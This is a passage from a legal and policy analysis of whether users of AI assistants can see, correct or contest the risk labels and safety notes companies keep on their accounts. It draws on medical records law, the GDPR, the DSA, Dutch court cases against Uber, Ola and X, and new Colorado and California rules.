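The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 164.524* (2020), a later edition of the same rule, also lets a provider refuse patients access to their records if a licensed health professional judges that access is reasonably likely to endanger the life or physical safety of the patient or someone else. The patient can then have a second professional who took no part in the decision review the refusal. HHS, the US health department, says that fear of upsetting a patient is not enough, and expects providers to use this exception extremely rarely.

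Patients can also ask for an amendment under section 164.526. A provider can refuse if the record is already accurate and complete, but it must explain why. The patient can respond with a statement of disagreement, which the provider must include whenever it discloses the disputed record in future. Unlike the Fair Credit Reporting Act, this rule doesn't require anyone to delete what they can't verify. An amendment usually adds to the record and leaves the original entry in place.

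### What happens when patients read their notes

Many health systems now let patients read their clinicians' notes online, a practice known as open notes. *Open Notes in Mental Health* (Monaci, Javaher and Barello, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of the practice. Patients consistently reported that they understood and remembered more about their care and felt more in control. A minority felt worried or judged. Clinicians often changed their wording, and some wrote less candidly. They generally had only a modest amount of extra work.

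The early American studies were small, and their findings were mostly positive. O'Neill, Chimowitz and Leveille (2019), in *Embracing the new age of transparency*, surveyed 85 people who had opened their psychotherapists' notes. About 94% thought sharing the notes was a good idea, and seven people were at least slightly offended by what they read. But only 24% of those invited responded. Denneson, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Patients’ Positive and Negative Responses to Reading Mental Health Clinical Notes Online*, surveyed 178 military veterans, many of whom felt more in control after reading their notes.

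Interviews with 28 veterans help explain why people react differently to their mental health notes. In *Trust in Mental Health Clinicians Among Patients Who Access Clinical Notes Online*, Cromer, Denneson and colleagues (2017) found that patients' trust often grew when the notes matched what the clinician had said in the session, and fell when patients found errors or judgmental language.

A much larger survey found more harm. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* (Fagerlund, Bärkås and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 6,157 people in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden who had recently received mental health care. About 45% reported a very positive experience with their records, and 29% reported a very negative one. In every country, at least 69% agreed that access helped them trust their clinicians more.

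Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues (2023), in *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, compared the Swedish part of this group with other Swedish patients, who appear in the last row:

| Group | People | Found an error | Found something missing | Felt offended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, mental health | 334 | 21% | 28% | 18% |
| Finland, mental health | 693 | 46% | 35% | 25% |
| Norway, mental health | 1,999 | 49% | 38% | 36% |
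| Sweden, mental health | 3,131 | 51% | 35% | 38% |
| Sweden, other patients | 9,203 | 36% | 26% | 18% |

Respondents chose to answer the survey on a patient portal, and most read their records often, so the percentages may not apply to all patients. Patients also reported the errors themselves, and nobody checked those reports. But the survey included people who had been in hospital or emergency care, whom smaller studies had often missed. Those patients probably resemble someone with a safety summary more than the average therapy client does.

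Estonian patients could read only a summary of their treatment, while Swedish patients could usually read full notes. That may partly explain why fewer Estonians took offence, and it is weak evidence that notes as short as OpenAI's would offend fewer people. But the survey link appeared elsewhere on the portal, so some of the Estonians may never have opened their records.

None of this shows whether reading a note ever leads to self-harm. Monaci and colleagues point out that few studies have tracked outcomes such as hospital admissions. Specialists seem more worried about withholding notes. In *The benefits and harms of open notes in mental health*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2021) polled 70 experts from six countries, who agreed that blocking access could do greater harm, for instance by making patients feel more stigmatised. The experts all had experience of open notes and may have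 favoured them more than most clinicians do.

### Rights that suit a safety summary

The medical comparison supports letting the teacher read the note on request. Many patients value access to their notes even though a large minority find something offensive in them, and under US law distress isn't a reason to refuse access. But a patient upset by a note can ask the clinician about it, and the teacher has no clinician to ask at OpenAI. The company could at least show each note with the conversation it came from and a way to reach a trained person.

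The studies looked at patients who had chosen to open their records, so they provide little evidence about unrequested notices. A message such as "We have recorded that you may be suicidal" could be cruel during a crisis. OpenAI could instead tell all users in advance that it may keep such notes, and let them view their own on a settings page. The page should require users to log in again. In the four-country survey, 11% of patients said someone had seen records they didn't want to share, and 3% said someone had demanded access.

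Keeping a label secret is pointless when its consequences would reveal it to the user, as some would. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets an adult choose someone for OpenAI to notify if the adult may need support. If the teacher's sister gets such an alert, she will probably tell the teacher, so OpenAI should explain it to the teacher at the same time.

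Correction should work more like a medical amendment than a credit dispute. If the March conversation was about the teacher's brother, only the teacher can say so. But someone in danger might tell the same story to get an unguarded answer. OpenAI could add the teacher's explanation to the note and have ChatGPT take both into account. If the story were true, this would do the teacher little harm, since at worst an occasional answer would be more careful than necessary.

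Deletion is more difficult, because a user could defeat the note's purpose by erasing it a minute before asking a dangerous question. The same user could, however, avoid the note by opening a new account or trying another chatbot. OpenAI could delay deletion by a week, because the most acute danger often passes within days, and publish a firm expiry date for the note. Users would also need a quicker answer than patients get, since a request for medical records can take 30 days or more.

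Most users would never ask to see their notes, and many who found a mistake wouldn't report it. In the four-country survey, 46% of patients who found an error or omission did nothing. So OpenAI would still have to check a sample of notes itself. It could also make the notes less upsetting to read by training the model to record what the user said without guessing at a diagnosis. Clinicians who tried this sometimes became less candid, but OpenAI could rerun its safety tests to see whether the gentler notes worked as well.

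### Notes about harm to others

Evasion is again a concern when the note is about violence. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT how to find his former partner's new address, and OpenAI records this along with an earlier threat. If he can read the note, he learns which questions were flagged and can ask further questions from another account.

OpenAI may tell the police about an imminent threat to others, but when it published *Helping people when they need it most*, it was not reporting self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

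Medical law also lets a provider refuse access to records if it is likely to endanger another person, or if it would probably identify someone who gave information in confidence. The second exception would suit a case like the Doe lawsuit, in which a woman reported her alleged stalker to OpenAI. If the company had recorded her report in a note about him, showing him the note could have put her in more danger.

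But some people with such notes are harmless and badly need to correct them. A new parent with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have unwanted thoughts of hurting the baby, be horrified by them and have no intention of acting on them. A summary could easily present these thoughts as a threat. ChatGPT might then treat the parent as dangerous, and the parent would have no idea why.

OpenAI could follow the medical rule and withhold a note about violence only when a qualified person judges that showing it would probably endanger someone. A second person would review the refusal. The parent could then see the note and explain it, but the man looking for his former partner could not. OpenAI would have to word its replies carefully, because a refusal could reveal the suspicion, as with banks' suspicious activity reports. It could tell everyone who asked that the file contains all the notes it can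 share.

OpenAI has less reason to keep its note secret once it has banned an account, because the user then knows that the company suspects something. OpenAI also lets people appeal its enforcement decisions. A summary of the note, without anything that could identify or endanger someone else, would help an innocent user answer the accusation.

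## What the law already requires

No court seems to have ruled on a risk label on an AI assistant account. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't cover a company's own records, so the closest precedents are European cases about taxi drivers, a mobile phone customer and a user of the social network X. Those cases suggest people in the European Union can already demand to see most labels, though probably not to have minor ones explained. In the United States, new rules on automated decisions take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027, but they cover things like jobs and loans and will rarely apply to a chatbot.

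### Seeing and correcting a label in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over information about them, including other people's opinions of them. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025) cites rulings by the EU's top court that treat doctors' assessments and other subjective judgments as personal data, and guidance from EU regulators that also includes the results of algorithms. A label such as "higher-risk account" is almost certainly personal data too, even though OpenAI made it for its own use.

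If the programmer lives in Amsterdam, they can ask OpenAI under article 15 for a copy of the label and the flagged requests. OpenAI normally has a month to answer and can't usually charge. The programmer doesn't have to give a reason or show that the label did any harm, so this right applies even to a label that only increases monitoring. But the programmer has to think of asking, because article 15 doesn't require OpenAI to announce each label.

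Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, if necessary by adding a statement. An adult in teen mode has an easy case, but the programmer's is harder because the requests are genuine and the dispute is about what they mean. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU court held that the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, but that the candidate couldn't use the right of correction to change wrong answers after the exam. A candidate could use it if, say, the examiners had mixed up two scripts. By analogy, the programmer can't have last week's requests rewritten, but could probably add the employer's permission to the file. It is unclear whether OpenAI would then have to remove the label.

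Article 21 lets people object to some uses of their data, including uses that a company justifies by its "legitimate interests". The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. OpenAI would have a strong argument for checking the programmer's requests for exploit code, but would find it harder to justify slowing down requests to rename spreadsheet columns.

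A company can withhold data to protect other people's rights, including trade secrets. National laws add exceptions, such as one in the Netherlands for preventing crime. Irion and colleagues stress that the company must show that withholding is necessary and proportionate in each case, and that these exceptions can justify withholding part of a file but not all of it.

People with work accounts and customers of apps built on OpenAI's API may have trouble using these rights. If the programmer has a work account, OpenAI may say that the employer is responsible for the data, even though OpenAI itself decides what to label. OpenAI's records identify a blocked app customer only by a code, so the customer would probably have to get that code from the app's developer before OpenAI could find the label.

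### Which decisions are significant enough

Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to a full right to contest a label. It restricts solely automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law allows them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

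A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract. The GDPR's examples of significant decisions are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and recruitment without human involvement. In their guidance, EU regulators consider how much a decision affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes them from something.

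A slowed answer almost certainly fails this test, since even half an hour of delay a day is far from a refused loan.

The significance of a switch to a weaker model is harder to judge. Someone who gets one blood-test question answered by Opus instead of Fable has lost very little. A freelance security tester whose assistant refuses most security work for three months may lose clients, and a court could well find that significant. The same label could therefore meet the test for one user but not for another.

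Users have the strongest claim when they are banned, particularly if the ban ends a paid contract or takes away a tool they need for work. A casual user who can open an account with a rival in minutes has a weaker claim, although the company has still ended their contract.

A restriction that users can't see may also qualify. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) reports that a Belgian court awarded Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, about €27,279 after Meta secretly reduced the visibility of his posts. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found that Meta's automated sanctions violated the GDPR. But a politician depends on reaching voters, so the ruling only weakly supports the case of a programmer who unknowingly gets more refusals.

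The decision must also be solely automated, a requirement that the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 interpreted in a way that helps users. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, gave her a score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and the bank had made the decision. The EU court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

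An AI company could argue, as SCHUFA did, that it only produces a risk score and that someone else decides what to do. After the *SCHUFA* ruling, that argument probably won't work if the company's reviewer nearly always follows the classifier's score.

A label about distress, such as a note that the teacher may be suicidal, is probably health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data. A company can base a significant automated decision on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. OpenAI's safety summaries mostly make answers more careful, a change that may not be significant enough for this rule to apply.

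### What an explanation has to contain

If a label leads to a decision under article 22, the user can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU court explained what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer's credit as too weak.

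According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may help to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

That suggestion is awkward for misuse labels. If OpenAI told the programmer that eight flags instead of twelve would have avoided the label, it would reveal roughly where the threshold is. But OpenAI could answer without a number: "Your account sent many requests about attacking login systems last week. Without them, our system would not have added a check to all your answers." That would show the programmer what to dispute without revealing much to an attacker.

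If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. Supporters of limited rights want an independent reviewer much like this. The ruling also bars national laws that exclude trade secrets from access as a general rule.

The small sum in this case suggests that a decision about a cheap subscription can also be significant. However, a bad credit assessment can follow someone to other companies, which OpenAI's labels so far do not. The right to an explanation also depends on article 22, as the ruling's wording in IDPC's *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025) shows. The programmer who gets slow answers can therefore probably obtain the label and the flags, but not an explanation of how the classifier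 reached its result.

### Uber and Ola drivers

Disputes between drivers and two ride-hailing companies test whether fraud detection justifies secrecy. Uber told several drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. Nobody had spoken to them first, and they lost a good deal of income. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes drivers for Ola, a rival, who wanted to see the "fraud probability score" that Ola kept on each of them.

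Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in WageIndicator's summary. Uber couldn't point to cases in which the team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

Both companies also argued that explaining their decisions would expose trade secrets and weaken their defences against fraud. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the court rejected the security argument. According to TaxiPoint, a taxi trade publication, the court considered the secrecy disproportionate to the harm that unexplained dismissals did to drivers. Ola had to explain how it used the fraud scores to allocate work and fares, and drivers could also see internal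 profiles and performance tags.

WageIndicator describes the Uber ruling more narrowly, saying that Uber had not justified a complete refusal. On that reading, a company could still withhold particular details if it explained why disclosing them would be dangerous.

In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

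The test for human involvement could matter a great deal for bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts worldwide in the first half of 2026. Reviewing each ban for one minute would have taken more than 200 full-time reviewers, and so brief a review might be only symbolic. Many of these bans are therefore probably automated in the legal sense. Whether they are also significant would depend on the user.

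The security argument may be stronger for AI companies than it was for Uber and Ola, because someone who learns to evade a biology classifier might do far more damage than a driver who beats a fraud score to steal some fares.

### Danny Mekić and the redacted labels

Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, posted on X in October 2023 to criticise an EU proposal for detecting images of child sexual abuse. X's systems wrongly linked the post to such images and hid his account from search suggestions. Mekić found out from other users. X answered his questions a month later with a general policy statement, and admitted the restriction only in January 2024, after lifting it.

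Mekić asked for his data under article 15 and, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), received about 10% of it. X eventually released notes from Guano, its internal moderation system, but blacked out large parts of them. On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the uncensored notes and went through them section by section. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), a Dutch legal consultancy's commentary, gives the results:

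| What X had hidden | Could X keep it hidden? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for adult or otherwise unsuitable content | No | X described a general risk of evasion but gave no concrete evidence |
| Advertising labels | No | They showed a level of reliability, not how the system worked |
| Spam-filter labels | No | There were few of them, and some were out of date |
| Account-security data | No | Mekić already knew most of it |
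| Technical data | No | X gave only general reasons |
| Exact times of automated actions | Yes | They could show operators of bots how fast X's systems react; the date was enough |
| Names of employees | Yes | They were other people's personal data, and Mekić didn't want them |

An AI company that followed this ruling could not withhold a whole file just by calling it confidential. It would have to explain why disclosing each withheld item would be dangerous. In the programmer's case, it could probably withhold the threshold and the exact times of the flags, but it would struggle to justify withholding the label itself or the requests it had visibly delayed.

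Irion and colleagues wrote their unpaid opinion in support of Mekić. They argued that Guano's notes record the results of moderation, not the logic behind them. An attacker would need a large number of files to work out the rules, which keep changing. Attackers could often learn as much by checking whether a post or account was still visible. A company that has reason to doubt a requester's identity can also ask for proof, which many attackers won't want to give.

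They conceded that the risk of evasion grows as users request more detail about how a company reached its decision, and that a file recording a suspected crime or systematic rule-breaking could justify a partial refusal. Few of X's decisions involve suspected crimes. By their count, X took about 4.5 million moderation actions in the Netherlands in six months and based only 1,506 of them on the law instead of its own terms. A larger share of cybersecurity labels probably concern conduct that would be criminal if the user had no permission. AI companies could therefore use the crime exception more often, and might use it against the programmer.

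The Dutch state secretary for justice played down the ruling, telling parliament that it applied existing law to one set of facts (Van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). But she accepted that companies can rely on the grounds for refusal only in exceptional circumstances.

Mekić needed two and a half years to win, and he had legal training. A label that lasts a week would expire before even the ordinary one-month deadline, so the right is more useful for contesting bans and labels that keep renewing, and for finding out afterwards what happened.

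### The Digital Services Act

Mekić also sued X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services that carry other people's content. The DSA gives users three protections that the GDPR doesn't. When a service that stores users' content restricts a user because their content breaks the law or the service's terms, it must send them a statement of reasons without being asked. If the service also makes that content public, it must normally let users complain internally and have qualified staff supervise the decisions on those complaints. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, whose decision doesn't bind the company.

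In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X should have told Mekić why it had hidden his account. X argued that explaining every restriction would be disproportionate, but Leerssen reports that the judge found no general exception for this in the DSA. Its exceptions are narrow and mainly cover deceptive bulk advertising and orders from public authorities. Where the DSA applies, a company therefore has less room for secrecy than under the GDPR. Leerssen accepts that explanations could in theory help spammers and criminals, but thinks the problem is remote while platforms explain so little.

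The DSA covers much less of an AI assistant than of a social network. Anthropic publishes reports under the Act, with figures on enforcement and complaints, for "certain features of Claude.ai", but its transparency page doesn't name the features. They are most likely the ones that let users publish something, such as a shared conversation, because Anthropic then stores a user's content and shows it to others.

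The law may only partly cover an ordinary private chat. The company stores the user's messages, so it might have to give reasons for a ban. But it doesn't show them to the public, so the user probably wouldn't have a right to an internal complaint process or an outside dispute body. The same would apply to the programmer's work in Codex.

The duty to give reasons also depends on the type of restriction. It covers hiding or removing content, stopping payments, and suspending an account or all or part of a service. A ban clearly qualifies. Switching a user to a weaker model might count as suspending part of a service, but a delay probably doesn't.

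According to the European Commission, outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed. Only 11% of appeals succeeded when Anthropic reviewed its own bans. The figures aren't directly comparable, because people who go to an outside body may have better cases, and a public post is easier to judge than a programmer's intentions. Still, they are a reason to doubt that companies find most of their own mistakes.

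Mekić also won on contract law. X's terms let it change the service without a valid reason, so the court refused to enforce that clause against a consumer. The court awarded him $1.87, a share of his subscription fee. A consumer who pays for an advanced AI model but gets a restricted one without being told might make the same argument, although a company could reply that preventing misuse is a valid reason. The programmer couldn't easily make that argument about an account their employer pays for.

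### Changes to European law

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would let companies refuse or charge for access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Irion and colleagues point out that a request is currently valid whatever the person wants the data for. Under the change, a company could dispute the motive of a programmer who asks to see their risk label to get faster answers. Another change would confirm that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would make automated bans easier to defend.

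The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it kept the existing definition of personal data. The Commission's narrower definition might have let OpenAI argue that the codes for app customers weren't personal data. White doesn't say whether the Council accepted the Commission's changes on access requests and automated decisions. Rudl criticises the Council for protecting trade secrets while weakening data protection (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

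When the Council announced its position, the European Parliament still had to agree on a position before the two could negotiate. The current rules on access and automated decisions remain in force until they pass a final text.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation, but it will rarely help with risk labels. It covers significant decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, lending and policing, but not decisions about how quickly a chatbot answers. Where the right applies, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Courts will probably take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account when they interpret this right, according to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision-Making and Trade Secrets* (2025), a law firm's commentary. The EU approved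 amendments to the AI Act in June 2026, but EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists no change to this right.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed one of the first broad American laws on AI decisions in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) gives the deadline for complying with the new version as 1 January 2027. California's regulations on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two:

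| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Covered decisions | Finance and lending, housing, education, employment, health care, insurance, essential government services and benefits | Finance and lending, housing, education, employment, health care |
| Role of the automated system | Must materially influence the decision | Must replace human decision-making, or nearly so |
| Organisations covered | Any size, including non-profits | Businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data |
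| Explanation | After an adverse decision, including the system's role | On request, including how the system used the person's data and what it produced |
| Correction | Factual errors, but not opinions, predictions or scores | Not in these regulations, though state privacy law has a separate right |

California also requires businesses to offer either a way to opt out of the automated system or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions for hiring and admissions.

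Neither list includes access to an AI assistant. OpenAI's label may make the programmer's job harder, but OpenAI isn't deciding whether to employ them. The laws could apply if another organisation used the label for a covered decision. If a clinic took bookings only through a chatbot, and the chatbot turned away a patient because of a misuse label, the clinic would have denied access to health care and the patient could ask why. In Colorado, however, the patient could correct a wrong date of birth but not a prediction that they were dangerous.

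Colorado's law department published interim draft rules for the state's automated decision-making law on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. The department said the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least a year to adjust after the rules are final. EPIC, a privacy group, told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let organisations keep avoiding responsibility for harm. Kerry Thornhill, in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, asks for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what human reviewers considered.

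California's general privacy law may be more useful than its new regulations. It gives residents the right to see the personal information a business holds about them, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that this includes inferences the business has made itself. A label such as "higher-risk account" appears to be such an inference. A Californian programmer could therefore ask OpenAI for the label and request a correction, though OpenAI could try to withhold trade secrets. No court appears to have ruled on whether this applies to an AI company's risk labels.

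### Rights by type of label

In this table, "settled" means the wording of EU law or a ruling on a similar record gives a fairly clear answer, though a company can still withhold particular details. Colorado's and California's new rules on automated decisions would add to the table only if someone used a risk label for one of the decisions those rules list.

| Label | See it (GDPR) | Correct it (GDPR) | Explanation and human review (GDPR) | Reasons without asking (DSA) |
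|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted under 18 | Settled: yes | Settled: yes, with proof of age | Untested: depends on what the user loses | Untested: probably no |
| Misuse label that slows answers | Untested: probably yes | Untested: the user can probably add context | Untested: almost certainly no | Untested: probably no |
| Misuse label that causes more refusals or a weaker model | Untested: probably yes, without thresholds | Untested: the user can probably add context | Untested: strongest for people who need the model for work | Untested: possibly, as a partial suspension |
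| Ban | Settled: yes, for the data behind it | Settled for factual errors; untested for judgments of intent | Untested for AI accounts: probably yes if automated and the user depends on the account | Settled for public features the Act covers; untested for private chats |
| Blocked customer of another company's app | Untested: OpenAI may need the customer's code | Untested | Untested: depends on the app | Untested |
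| Note about distress | Untested: probably yes, unless it endangers someone | Settled for factual errors; untested for judgments | Untested: stricter rules if the effect is significant | Untested: probably no |
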